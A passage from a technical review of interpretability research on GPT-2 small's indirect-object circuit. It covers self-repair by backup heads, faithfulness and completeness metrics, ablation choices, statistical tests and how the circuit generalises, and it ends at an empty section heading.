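Evidence from other models also shows that self-repair doesn't require dropout. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in Pythia models, which had no dropout, and in Llama, whose developers report no dropout according to *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025). McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression in Pythia as well, though it was weaker than in GPT-2. The lack of dropout could explain the difference, but so could Pythia's use of separate matrices to embed and unembed tokens.

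In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) report that in five of the seven model families they studied, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote, even when nothing has been removed. The reversal grows with the size of the previous layer's contribution, so removing that contribution should also remove some of the opposition to it. The exceptions were GPT-2 and Phi, and the researchers suggest that dropout may be the reason. If so, dropout discourages at least one form of compensation. Their measure averages over whole layers, so the GPT-2 result is consistent with GPT-2 small having two suppression heads.

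Measuring self-repair in models that differ only in dropout would directly show how much dropout contributes to it. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* describes such models, including Pythia models trained with dropout rates of 0, 0.1 and 0.3, but it compares them on their abilities and how easily they can be edited, not on self-repair.

McGrath and colleagues offer a different conjecture, which they call natural dropout. If training updates occasionally break a component, a model that can work without it would do better, even if nobody deliberately switches components off during training.

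Rushing and Nanda propose that many layers do the same kind of work, each improving on the prediction it receives. This explanation, which they call the iterative inference hypothesis, does not involve robustness. Several heads can move names, and the earliest ones usually do so first. If those heads are removed, the name still needs moving when the residual stream reaches the later ones, so they move it. On general text, the backup heads sometimes move names in an intact model. They also did so when Rushing and Nanda gave them the residual stream that the name movers normally read.

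This fits McDougall and colleagues' finding from the weights that a name mover's output reduces the backups' attention to the name it has copied. The hypothesis would also explain why the backups are so varied, since they would be ordinary heads with other functions. But it probably doesn't cover every head. Rushing and Nanda had the impression that previous token heads and induction heads are not repaired in this way, and they suggest that some tasks are too basic, or too complex, for several layers to share.

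## How much of the behaviour do the name movers and their circuit account for?

Path patching identified the name movers as the heads that do most to raise the logit difference, yet removing all three lowers it by only 5% in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues also report that their circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance, but this figure measures the whole circuit rather than the effect of removing the name movers.

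| Quantity | Heads concerned | What the experimenter changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | Three name movers | What the heads send straight to the logits, with all other heads held fixed | At least 2.1 of 2.57, or 82% (a rough estimate, explained below) |
| Loss on removal | Three name movers | The heads' outputs, with later heads free to respond | 5%, or 11% on Gong and colleagues' prompts |
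| Performance in isolation | All 26 circuit heads | The outputs of everything outside the circuit except the MLPs | 3.10 of 3.56, or 87% |

### What the name movers contribute directly

TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo* uses direct logit attribution to break down the logit difference between the right and wrong names, which averages 3.55 over eight prompts. Before layer 7, the residual stream at END shows no useful preference for the right name. Attention layer 9 then supplies almost all of the logit difference, mainly through heads 9.6 and 9.9. Attention layers 10 and 11 reduce it, because their negative heads outweigh their helpful heads, such as 10.0.

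A head's share of the logit difference is harder to state when some contributions are negative. According to the demo, head 10.7 makes the wrong name seven times more likely relative to the right one, a contribution of −ln 7 ≈ −1.9. The other components must therefore add up to about 5.5 to give the final difference of 3.55. A head that contributed 2.0 would account for 56% of the final difference but only 36% of the 5.5.

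Wang and colleagues plot the direct effects of single heads without listing them, but knockout results give an estimate for the three name movers together:

contribution = fall in logit difference + compensation

On Gong and colleagues' prompts, the fall was 0.28 (from 2.57 to 2.29), and the eight backup heads added 1.11. In a separate experiment, McDougall and colleagues found that the negative heads supplied 39% of the compensation. If that also held on Gong and colleagues' prompts, the backups would have supplied at most 61%, and the total compensation would have been at least 1.11 / 0.61 ≈ 1.82. The name movers would then have contributed at least 0.28 + 1.82 = 2.10, or 82% of the original 2.57. Counting only the backups' compensation gives an estimate of 0.28 + 1.11 = 1.39, or 54%.

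### Why removing them costs so little

When Wang and colleagues removed the name movers, later heads made up for most of the loss. An experiment in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* shows that much of this response comes from opposition that is already present in the intact model. It used pairs of prompts with the two names exchanged, and moved the outputs of 9.6 and 9.9 in steps from their normal values to those on the partner prompt. If λ is 1 for the normal output and −1 for the partner's, the contribution of a later head r followed a straight line:

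E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

Seven of the ten heads tested in layers 10 and 11 fitted this line, and all seven had a negative slope γ_r. Such a head helps the right name less, or opposes it more, as the signal from 9.6 and 9.9 gets stronger. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, followed by 11.2 at −0.13. Even name mover 10.0 had a slightly negative slope (−0.05), so it contributes a little less as the signal from the other two gets stronger.

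Two of the backup heads, 10.1 and 10.6, showed no measurable response. This is surprising for backups, although the experiment left 10.0 in place and swapped one name for the other instead of removing the name movers' output.

### Faithfulness

Wang and colleagues wanted to check whether they had found all the heads involved and whether each one was needed. They defined three tests, all of which use the average logit difference when only a circuit C is running:

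F(C) = mean over prompts of [logit of IO − logit of S], with every head outside C mean-ablated

For the full model M, F(M) is 3.56. The first test, faithfulness, compares the two:

faithfulness gap = |F(M) − F(C)|

The 26-head circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, which leaves 3.10, or about 87% of the full model's value. The odds in favour of the right name are about 22 to 1 for the circuit and about 35 to 1 for the full model.

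The 87% includes the contributions of the circuit's other attention heads and of every MLP, since the MLPs all keep running during the test. It also depends on how strict the test is. In a later post, *some lessons learned from studying indirect object*, one of the researchers restricted each head to the connections in the circuit diagram, which left a logit difference of 1.85, or about 50%, with a standard deviation of 2.13.

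### Completeness

Suppose that a model has two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, and either one is enough to produce the answer. C₁ on its own would be perfectly faithful, but an explanation that mentioned only C₁ would leave out half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues' completeness test is meant to catch this. It removes the same set of heads K from the circuit and from the full model, and compares what remains:

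incompleteness = |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

Here C \ K means the circuit without K. If C = C₁ and K = C₁, the circuit is empty and fails, while the model without K still has C₂ and succeeds. This large gap means the circuit is incomplete. A complete circuit should have a small gap for every K.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues searched for bad cases in three ways:

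- They chose ten subsets at random.
- They removed one whole class of heads at a time, such as all the name movers.
- They used a greedy search, which repeatedly drew ten of the remaining heads at random and added the one with the largest effect to K.

They found only small gaps with the first two methods. But the random subsets are a fairly weak test. Removing one takes out half of the circuit on average, and only one in 16 leaves all four S-inhibition heads in place. The circuit and the model may match simply because both then do the task badly.

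The greedy search found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's normal logit difference. The faithfulness figure is also 87%, but this is a coincidence. The circuit therefore fails the hardest version of the test, because removing some combinations of heads affects the circuit and the model very differently.

It is hard to tell from these combinations what the circuit lacks, because each of the four that Wang and colleagues list mixes several classes of head. One consists of name movers 9.9 and 9.6, induction heads 5.5 and 5.8, and previous token head 2.2. Head 9.9 appears in three of the four, and all four contain at least one induction head and one previous token head. The model may therefore have other ways of detecting the repeated name, but the researchers did not investigate this.

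Another informative choice of K is the entire circuit. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* describes an experiment on 1,000 prompt pairs in which replacing the outputs of all 144 heads with their outputs on ABC prompts lowered the logit difference by 3.68. Replacing the outputs of only the 26 circuit heads lowered it by about 4.7. The incompleteness gap for this K is the difference between these two drops, about 1.0.

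Removing the circuit thus reduces the model's preference for the indirect object more than removing every attention head does. The other 118 heads appear to favour the subject's name once the circuit is gone, so the circuit can't account for everything the attention heads do on these prompts. The figure is not directly comparable with the 3.09, because the experiment replaced the heads' outputs at every token position and used individual ABC prompts instead of averages.

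### A smaller circuit with a better faithfulness score

Wang and colleagues also tested what they called a naive circuit, with 13 heads: the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads, and two each of the induction, duplicate token and previous token heads. It has no backup or negative heads. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, less than a quarter of the full circuit's, even though it has half as many heads.

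The naive circuit can leave out heads that normally have little effect, or heads whose effects cancel, without getting a worse faithfulness score. The negative heads lower the logit difference and the backup heads raise it slightly, so the errors from omitting the two groups partly cancel.

This result is good evidence that the name movers can do the last step without help. When the S-inhibition heads direct them, these three name-copying heads are enough to give roughly the model's normal preference for "Mary". But other heads can also do this step. Removing the name movers from the naive circuit leaves no head with that role, yet the full model keeps about 95% of its logit difference when they are removed.

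The completeness test distinguishes the naive circuit from the one that includes backup and negative heads, while the faithfulness test does not. When Wang and colleagues removed random sets or whole classes of heads from both the model and the naive circuit, the model did much better than the circuit. The backup heads improve the explanation because they account for what happens after other heads are knocked out. But the greedy search found similarly large gaps between model and circuit for both circuits, so adding the backup and negative heads did not fix the worst cases.

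### Minimality

A circuit could pass both tests by including heads that do nothing. To rule this out, Wang and colleagues looked for a set K, for each head v, such that removing v matters once K is gone:

minimality score = |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

In the example with two identical circuits, removing a head from C₁ has no effect while C₂ is intact. If K = C₂, the same removal destroys the behaviour, which proves that the head has a use. Every head in the 26-head circuit had a score of at least 1% of the model's logit difference. For the name movers, the researchers removed the three heads one after another:

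| Head removed | Removed before it | Logit difference before | Logit difference after | Score, as a share of 3.56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | None | 2.62 | 2.26 | 10% |
| 10.0 | 9.9 | 2.26 | 1.91 | 10% |
| 9.6 | 9.9 and 10.0 | 1.91 | 2.11 | 6% |

In the last row, removing 9.6 raised the logit difference, though removing a helpful head should lower it. The head passes only because the score ignores the sign. One likely reason for the increase is that the negative and backup heads more than made up for the loss of 9.6. In the intact model, 9.6 makes one of the largest direct contributions, so the result does not mean that it is harmful there. Removing the heads in a different order could also have given different scores.

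The results for whole classes show how badly removal can understate the name movers' role:

| Class removed from the circuit | Logit difference left |
|---|---|
| None | 2.62 |
| Negative name mover heads | 4.07 |
| Name mover heads | 2.11 |
| Previous token heads | 1.31 |
| Induction heads | 0.97 |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.60 |
| S-inhibition heads | 0.24 |

The name movers seem to matter least of the helpful classes in this table. Losing the S-inhibition heads deprives all the name-copying heads of the signal that directs their attention, while losing the name movers still leaves eight backups. When Wang and colleagues also removed six of the backups, the logit difference fell from 2.11 to 0.81. The largest single drop among these was 0.42, for head 11.2, compared with 0.36 for head 9.9, even though 11.2 mostly favours the subject's name in the intact model. Minimality scores therefore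 show that a head can matter, but they do not rank heads by how much they normally matter.

These figures are also hard to reconcile with the other two tests. The intact circuit's logit difference is 2.62 here, or 74% of the model's, but 3.10 in the faithfulness test. Wang and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. They also report that the incompleteness gaps for whole classes were small, but using 2.11 for the circuit without its name movers and about 3.4 for the full model without them gives a gap of about 1.3 for that class.

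### Redundancy and logic gates

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain why redundant heads are easy to miss. They describe a circuit as a combination of AND, OR and ADDER gates, in which several components send signals to one receiver. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs only one, and an ADDER gate sums them.

In a toy model that illustrates this, two heads each send a value of 1 to the receiver, except in the ADDER gate, where one sends 1.5. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and x is the sum of the inputs.

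| Gate | Receiver's output | Both heads active | One removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ReLU(x − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | ReLU(x) | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 0 |

Most circuit searches remove one component at a time from a model running on an ordinary prompt. This finds every input to an AND or ADDER gate but misses the inputs to an OR gate, because either input alone is enough to activate the gate. A search that makes its deletions permanent, as ACDC does, finds one of the two. It deletes whichever head it tests first, since that has no effect, and keeps the other, since the gate now depends on it.

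Activation patching, which restores one component at a time on a corrupted prompt, finds both inputs to an OR gate because either is enough to turn the gate on. It misses the inputs to an AND gate because restoring one has no effect while the other is still corrupted.

A circuit can therefore be as faithful as possible with only one input to each OR gate. If the name movers and their backups were the inputs to such a gate, a circuit with either group would pass a faithfulness test, much as the naive circuit does. Finding the other group by removal alone requires removing the right heads together. Wang and colleagues did this when they removed all three name movers, but there are too many possible combinations to check them all in practice.

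Chen and colleagues instead run both kinds of search and compare the results. They label a connection AND if only the removal search keeps it, OR if only the restoration search keeps it, and ADDER if both do. If one search keeps many more connections than the other, some ADDER connections get the wrong label.

They applied this to GPT-2 small with ACDC and matched the results to the published circuit:

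- The name movers receive AND connections from the S-inhibition and induction heads, which do different jobs.
- The backup heads receive OR connections from several S-inhibition heads, any of which may be enough.
- The output receives ADDER connections from all three name movers.

Chen and colleagues also tested completeness, using a simpler definition than Wang and colleagues'. They removed the whole circuit and measured how badly the model then performed. For circuits of the same size, from 100 to 5,000 connections, removing those found by combining both searches hurt performance more than removing those found by removal alone. The combined circuits also varied less from one run to another. On their own, however, the two kinds of circuit performed about equally well, so a high faithfulness score is weak evidence that a search has found all the redundant parts.

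The ADDER label for the name movers describes only their direct connections to the output, where the residual stream adds their contributions. Knocking out a whole head also changes what it sends to the backup and negative heads, so knocking out all three can have a smaller effect than the sum of their direct contributions without contradicting the label.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* provides a measure that includes these other paths:

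interaction = effect of removing a head − effect of restoring it

In the toy model, the interaction is −1 for an input to the OR gate, +1 for an input to the AND gate and 0 for an input to the ADDER gate. In GPT-2 small, the average interaction was negative for name mover 9.9 and positive for S-inhibition head 8.6. Taken as a whole, head 9.9 therefore behaves partly like an input to an OR gate, which fits the existence of backups. The choice of experiment can greatly change which heads look important. When all the heads were ranked by removal and again by restoration, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.51 with ABC prompts, compared with 0.92 when the corrupted prompts exchanged the two names.

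The three gates alone cannot explain why removing head 9.6 raised the circuit's logit difference. In each gate, an active input either helps turn on the receiver or has no effect on it. But the name movers' output makes the backup name movers copy "Mary" less, and none of the gates describes such an effect.

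## Does the faithfulness score survive a change in how it is measured?

The 87% faithfulness score Wang and colleagues reported for their circuit depends on several measurement choices that they could reasonably have made differently. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) varied these choices in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* and measured the same circuit again. Some versions of the test raised its score well above 100%, while others lowered it. The seven earlier studies they compared all used different combinations of choices, so the problem is not limited to this circuit.

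The faithfulness score here is the circuit's logit difference as a percentage of the full model's. Above 100%, the circuit puts the correct name's logit further above that of the subject's name than the full model does, and below zero it gives the subject's name the higher logit.

### The choices behind the 87%

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections between heads, but they tested it by ablating whole heads. Under that test, a head in the circuit can read whatever the other circuit heads write, whether or not the diagram connects them. Miller and colleagues instead replaced the signal on every connection outside the diagram, which raised the score substantially. When they also respected the circuit's token positions, the median score was well over 100%. They find this concerning because that version of the test best represents the original hypothesis.

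The score may rise because the published diagram has no connections from the name movers to the backup and negative heads. When those links are cut, these heads no longer receive the name movers' output, so they should respond as if the name movers were missing, even though the name movers are still contributing. However, one of the circuit's discoverers also restricted the heads to their listed connections and got only about 50%, so other details of the test must matter too.

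| Choice | Original test | Alternative | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to ablate | Heads | Connections | Substantially higher |
| Replacement value | Mean over ABC prompts | Value from one ABC prompt | Lower |
| ABC prompts in the mean | About seven per template | More | Higher |
| Token positions | Only those in the circuit stay intact | No distinction between positions | Lower |
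| Order of averaging | Average the logit differences, then divide | Divide for each prompt, then average | Substantially higher |

The drop from using single ABC prompts was statistically significant when Miller and colleagues ablated heads, but not when they ablated connections. This fits the finding that larger samples give higher scores, since a single prompt is a sample of one. A mean over seven prompts still contains a trace of each prompt's names, which may interfere with the circuit. If so, the original test slightly understated how well the circuit works.

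The faithfulness score was also consistently higher on prompts that name the subject first (BABA) than on prompts that name the indirect object first (ABBA), so the overall score depends on the proportion of each.

Most of these results concern only the score, but the median above 100% suggests that the diagram leaves out connections that suppress the right answer in the full model. Miller and colleagues also point out that a different test might have led Wang and colleagues to a different circuit. This applies more to the borderline heads than to the name movers, which path patching had identified by their large direct effects before anyone calculated a faithfulness score.

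### How averaging hides errors

Suppose that the full model has logit differences of 4 and 2 on two prompts, and the circuit has 6 and 0.

| Prompt | Full model | Circuit | Circuit as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 6 | 150% |
| Second | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Average logit difference | 3 | 3 | 100% |

Averaging the logit differences first, as Wang and colleagues did, gives a perfect score of 100%, although the circuit is off by 2 on both prompts. Averaging the two percentages gives 75%. The results differ because the first method weights each prompt by the strength of the model's own preference. If mᵢ is the model's logit difference on prompt i and fᵢ is the circuit's, then

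Σ fᵢ / Σ mᵢ = Σ wᵢ (fᵢ / mᵢ), where wᵢ = mᵢ / Σ mⱼ

In the example, the weights are 2/3 and 1/3, and 2/3 × 150% + 1/3 × 0% = 100%.

On the real prompts, averaging the percentages gave the higher score. This can happen when the circuit does relatively well on prompts where the model has only a weak preference, because a few such prompts can dominate the average. If the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the circuit scores 20,000% on that prompt. Miller and colleagues found several outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, so the original order of averaging is more stable, even though it hides errors that cancel out.

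Even without the outliers, scores for individual prompts vary widely, with the middle half spanning up to 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but unfaithful on many individual prompts, and they recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average. This variation weakens the claim that the 26 heads reproduce the model's behaviour, but it does not show which heads cause the errors or whether the name movers copy the right name on those prompts.

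### The task depends on the ablation

Miller and colleagues also defend scores that change with the test. The choice of ablation determines how much of the task the circuit must perform. Replacing activations with their means over ABC prompts preserves the signal that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to choose between the names. Zero ablation removes that signal, so a successful circuit would also need the components that detect that a name is due. A circuit could therefore pass the first test and fail the second without contradiction.

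They illustrate this with a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known exactly, because a compiler called Tracr generated its weights from a program. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only position information, which is the same for every input. Replacing the connection's value with the value it has on another input therefore changes nothing, which makes the connection seem unnecessary. Replacing it with zero removes the position information and breaks the model.

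Each ablation therefore has its own correct circuit. Conmy and colleagues had judged three automated searches based on resampling against the zero-ablation circuit, and the searches seemed to miss part of it. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the searches to work on connections and compared all three with the resampling circuit, which all three recovered perfectly.

This is a good defence of the choice of ABC prompts. It treats the 87% as a narrow measure of how much of the model's average preference for the indirect object the 26 heads reproduce when the context already calls for a name and all the MLPs are running. But the defence does not cover every choice. Miller and colleagues argue that researchers who specify connections and token positions should test them, and the circuit's median score on that test was well over 100%. Defining the question precisely also does not reduce the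 large spread in scores between prompts.

### Choosing the least harmful replacement

Li and Janson (2024) argue in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that most ablations do two kinds of damage. They delete the information a component carried, which is the effect researchers want to measure. They can also insert misleading information, which Li and Janson call spoofing.

Their example is a classifier that relies on a single component to tell two inputs apart. If the component's information is missing, the classifier should give each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. If an experimenter instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 1 and the loss is infinite. Only the first loss reflects how much the classifier relies on the component.

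To keep spoofing to a minimum, Li and Janson replace the component with the constant that does the least harm:

a* = the value of a that minimises the mean over prompts of KL(full model, model with the component set to a)

The replacement a* is found by gradient descent, usually starting from the component's mean. Because a* is the same for every prompt, it contains no information about which name is correct. No other replacement that is independent of the prompt can give a lower average loss. This includes a randomly drawn replacement, because its average loss is the average over the constants it might take, and none of those constants has a lower loss than a*.

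Li and Janson compared the methods on single heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, using the names task. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 33% of the loss under mean ablation, 18% of the loss from resampling random task prompts and 11% of the loss from zeroing. It was 89% of the loss from a matched ABC prompt, which suggests that such prompts cause little spoofing. It was only 32% of the loss from means over ABC prompts, but Li and Janson mixed templates in their means. Wang and colleagues averaged separately for each template, so their means probably disrupted the model less.

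The choice of replacement also changed how the hand-built circuit compared with circuits from an automated search:

| Replacement value | Best automated circuit, by size | Its loss relative to the hand-built circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal constant | Same number of connections | 29% lower |
| Mean, resampled or matched ABC value | Fewer connections | 84% to 85% lower |

Li and Janson consider the hand-built circuit close to the best for its size under optimal ablation, though it looks badly chosen under the other methods. They take this as evidence for optimal ablation, reasoning that Wang and colleagues' careful analysis probably found the important components. That may be right, but the argument assumes the circuit is largely correct, so the result cannot also be independent evidence for the circuit.

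Optimal ablation gives a best case, because the search fits the constants to the task and the circuit. The constants can still supply information that all the prompts share, such as that a name comes next. KL divergence also covers the model's predictions for every word, so the 29% cannot be compared with Wang and colleagues' 87%. These results are evidence about which heads and connections belong in the circuit, since other circuits of the same size can imitate the model better, but they do not test what the name movers do.

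For the name movers, the replacement value matters mainly because later heads respond to it. In the name-swapping experiment from *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, the slope for negative head 10.7 implies that replacing the outputs of 9.6 and 9.9 with their averages across the two prompts raises 10.7's contribution to the right answer by 0.89, while a complete swap raises it by 1.78. Two experiments that both "remove" the name movers' signal can therefore cause different amounts of compensation, even though the name movers' normal direct contribution is the same in both.

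### Statistical tests of the circuit

A score of 87% is hard to interpret without knowing what other circuits would score. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) developed five tests and applied them to six circuits, including this one. Two of the others came from compiled models like the one above, so their correct circuits were known, and the remaining three came from trained transformers.

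| Test | Null hypothesis | Result for this circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit has a 40% to 60% chance of a larger logit difference than the model on a random prompt | Rejected: it had a larger one on 24% of prompts |
| Independence | With the circuit removed, the remaining model's logit difference is statistically independent of the full model's | Rejected (p = 0.01) |
| Minimality | Removing a given connection has more effect than removing an irrelevant one, over 90% of the time | Rejected for some connections |
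| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than a random circuit less than 90% of the time | Rejected, even for random circuits with 90% of the model's connections |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more harm than removing a random circuit at most 90% of the time | Rejected |

Rejecting the null hypothesis counts against the circuit in the three stricter tests (equivalence, independence and minimality) and in its favour in the tests of sufficiency and partial necessity. The circuit is therefore far better than chance but falls short of the ideal in all three stricter tests. The two compiled circuits fully met the ideal.

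The equivalence test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the model, regardless of the margin. The invented circuit with logit differences of 6 and 0 would pass because it scores higher once and lower once, while a circuit that was always 0.01 below the model would fail. The names circuit's failure is therefore less damaging than it sounds, since a circuit that recovers 87% of the model's average logit difference will usually score a little lower than the model. The other three circuits from trained transformers score higher than their models on only 3% to 10% of inputs, so by this measure the names circuit is the most faithful of the four. For sufficiency, Shi and colleagues used the squared difference between circuit and model on each prompt, so errors in opposite directions could not cancel.

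The independence test removes the circuit and compares the remaining model's scores with the full model's. It then shuffles the scores to see how strong a relationship chance alone would produce. The real relationship was stronger, so the rest of the model still carries some information relevant to the task. This suggests that the list of 26 heads is incomplete, which agrees with the large gaps Wang and colleagues found in their completeness test. But a low p-value does not show how much information remains.

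To test whether the circuit is minimal, Shi and colleagues first measured the effect of removing an irrelevant connection. They added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new connections and recorded the change, repeating this 10,000 times. They then compared the results with the effect of removing each of the circuit's own connections. About 20% of the circuit's connections could be removed with little loss of faithfulness.

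Redundancy may explain some of this. In their minimality test, Wang and colleagues could remove other heads before testing a given head, which can reveal whether it is useful as a backup. Shi and colleagues removed single connections from an intact circuit, where a connection that matters only after other components fail will look unnecessary. Their result therefore suggests that the diagram has more connections than normal operation requires, but it doesn't show that any of the 26 heads is superfluous.

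In the partial necessity test, removing the circuit did more harm than removing the entire model when the replacement values came from prompts with other names, but not when they were zeros. This matches the finding that replacing the outputs of the circuit's 26 heads lowers the logit difference more than replacing those of all 144. Shi and colleagues conclude that the harm done by removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

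### Benchmark scores

Researchers also use the word "faithfulness" for two different aims. *MIB*, the benchmark that includes the position and token signals, separates them. One aim is to find the components that help with a task. The other is to find every component that affects it, including those that do harm. For both, the benchmark defines the faithfulness of a circuit C in a model N as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

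Here m is the logit difference between the right answer and the answer to the altered prompt, and m(∅) is its value with every component ablated. Removing all of GPT-2 small's heads leaves a logit difference near zero, so subtracting m(∅) alone would hardly change the original 87%.

The benchmark scores search methods rather than individual circuits. For each method, it plots f against circuit size at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. The area under the curve measures how well the method finds helpful components. The area between the curve and f = 1 measures how far the circuits are from the model's behaviour, so zero is ideal.

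The second measure should give better scores to circuits that include the negative heads, but an imperfect circuit can get closer to the model without them. In Wang and colleagues' minimality experiments, removing the two negative heads, which are active in the model, moved the circuit's logit difference from 26% below the model's to 14% above it.

On GPT-2 small and the names task, several methods came very close to the ideal:

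| Search method | Distance from the model |
|---|---|
| Patching each connection in turn | 0.02 |
| Edge attribution patching, with altered prompts | 0.03 |
| Edge attribution patching, with means | 0.29 |
| Edge attribution patching, with optimal constants | 0.30 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 |
| Random scores | 0.75 |

All the evaluations used altered prompts, so methods that also searched with altered prompts had an advantage. The benchmark's developers expected this advantage, and it agrees with what Miller and colleagues found in compiled models. The poor result for optimal constants is therefore not a fair test of Li and Janson's proposal, which was to use them for evaluation too.

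A good score does not guarantee that a method finds the right components. The benchmark includes a model trained to perform the names task with a known circuit, and measures how well each method distinguishes that circuit's connections from the rest. Patching each connection in turn had the best distance score on GPT-2 small, but it got 0.28 on this test, below the 0.44 from scoring connections at random. The developers suggest that they may have used too few examples, and that testing connections separately can miss their joint effects.

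The distance score is also a poor measure of very small circuits, because it gives equal weight to equal ranges of size. A method whose circuits recovered nothing with up to 1% of connections and everything from 2% upwards would have a distance of only about 0.015. Scores at a single size can be much worse. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports results for edge attribution patching on GPT-2 with 5% of connections. Circuits found on ABBA prompts had a faithfulness of −0.12 on those prompts, and the figure for BABA prompts was 0.12. These results need not conflict with the benchmark's, since the prompts and other details differ, but they show how much the assessment of a search method can depend on the evaluation. They apply to automatically discovered circuits, not to the hand-built list.

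### Can several circuits pass the same test?

Even a perfect score would not prove that a circuit is the only explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to examine every circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its answers perfectly, and each had on average about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates.

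They also tried starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. They tested only two candidate algorithms, but found 159 ways to match one or the other to the network's neurons so that interventions on the algorithm and the network always had the same effect, with at least one match for each algorithm. Intervening on a network's internal values therefore doesn't guarantee a unique explanation either.

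The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. A model like GPT-2 small, which uses the same heads for many tasks, may therefore have fewer interpretations than its size suggests, but the researchers did not test language models.

The 13-head naive circuit has a better faithfulness score than the 26-head circuit, so non-uniqueness is a serious objection to treating the list of 26 heads as the only correct one. It is a weaker objection to the name movers' role, because the evidence that they copy names comes from their weights, their attention and interventions on the S-inhibition heads, as well as from the circuit's performance. Any rival explanation would have to account for all of this evidence. Méloux and colleagues mention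 testing an explanation against several criteria as one way forward. Another is to accept several explanations if each one predicts the model's behaviour or helps to control it.

Repeating the same search can also give different answers. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a discovered circuit as an estimate from a sample. They found that a component's measured effect varies widely from one input to another, and that fast approximations such as edge attribution patching add further error. As a result, small changes in the data or settings can produce very different circuits. They recommend that researchers routinely report how stable their circuits are.

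In the names circuit, this problem is most likely to affect the backup heads near the arbitrary 2% cut-off. Another sample of prompts could easily change which of them are included. The name movers have much larger direct effects, and several independent searches have also found them.

He and colleagues show that fixing a measure and a threshold can sometimes identify a unique smallest set of heads. They looked for the smallest set that reached 0.9 on their measure of sufficiency for the names task. In each of the five models that differ only in their random seed, exactly one pair of heads reached that score. GPT-2 small needed three heads, since no single head scored above 0.073 and no pair above 0.466. When they raised the threshold to 0.95, the smallest set they found in GPT-2 small grew to four heads, and some of the other models needed three instead of two.

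## Does the account hold for prompts outside the original templates?

The 15 templates that Wang and colleagues wrote are similar. When a prompt departs from their pattern, GPT-2 small might stop using the name movers, or it might use them but direct their attention differently. Even if neither changes, the circuit's faithfulness score can, because it also depends on the rest of the model. In tests on changed prompts, the model has mostly used the same heads, but the faithfulness score has been different. It is harder to tell whether the model still directs the heads' attention in the same way.

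### Repeating the indirect object's name

Wang and colleagues used their account to predict when the model would fail. If it chooses "Mary" by detecting that "John" occurs twice, it should do worse when both names occur twice. To test this, they added a short sentence before the main clause, such as "Mary had a good day" or "Mary was tired". As a control, they put the subject's name in the added sentence instead, as in "John had a good day".

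| Prompts | Mean logit difference | Mean probability of IO | Subject preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original templates | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Added sentence about the subject | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Added sentence about the indirect object | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

The added sentence does no harm when it is about John, so extra text alone does not cause the damage. But the distance between mentions of John could still explain it. In the control prompts, the last "John" has another "John" in the sentence just before it, while in the test prompts the nearest one is two sentences back. Adding a sentence about a third person would show whether this distance matters.

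The prediction was right about the direction of the effect, but the three-step rule implies a more complete failure. Applying the rule would eliminate both names and leave nothing to output, yet the model still ranked the right name higher on 76.6% of the prompts. The rule therefore only approximates what the model does. The result is also weak evidence for the roles of individual heads, because anyone who knew the rule could have made the same prediction without knowing about the circuit. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people could have found these examples without the circuit.

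The researchers observed that the S-inhibition heads, which normally attend to S2, also attended to the second "Mary". This fits the account, since those heads would then steer the name movers' attention away from both names. However, they did not trace the effect further.

Repetition alone may not be enough to cause the problem. A small informal experiment put the second "Mary" in a place name, so that the two people went to "Mary Park" instead of, say, "Cedar Park". Over 128 matched pairs of prompts, this lowered the logit difference by only 0.23 on average, and the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 94.5% of the time instead of 95.4%. At the second "Mary", the duplicate token heads gave more than half of their attention to the first. But the S-inhibition heads still attended mostly to S2, and the name movers mostly to the indirect object.

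The difference may arise because "Mary" is the subject of "Mary had a good day" but doesn't refer to a person in "Mary Park". If so, the S-inhibition heads attend to something more specific than a repeated name, but the original experiments did not establish what determines where they attend.

### Prompts on which the circuit beats the model

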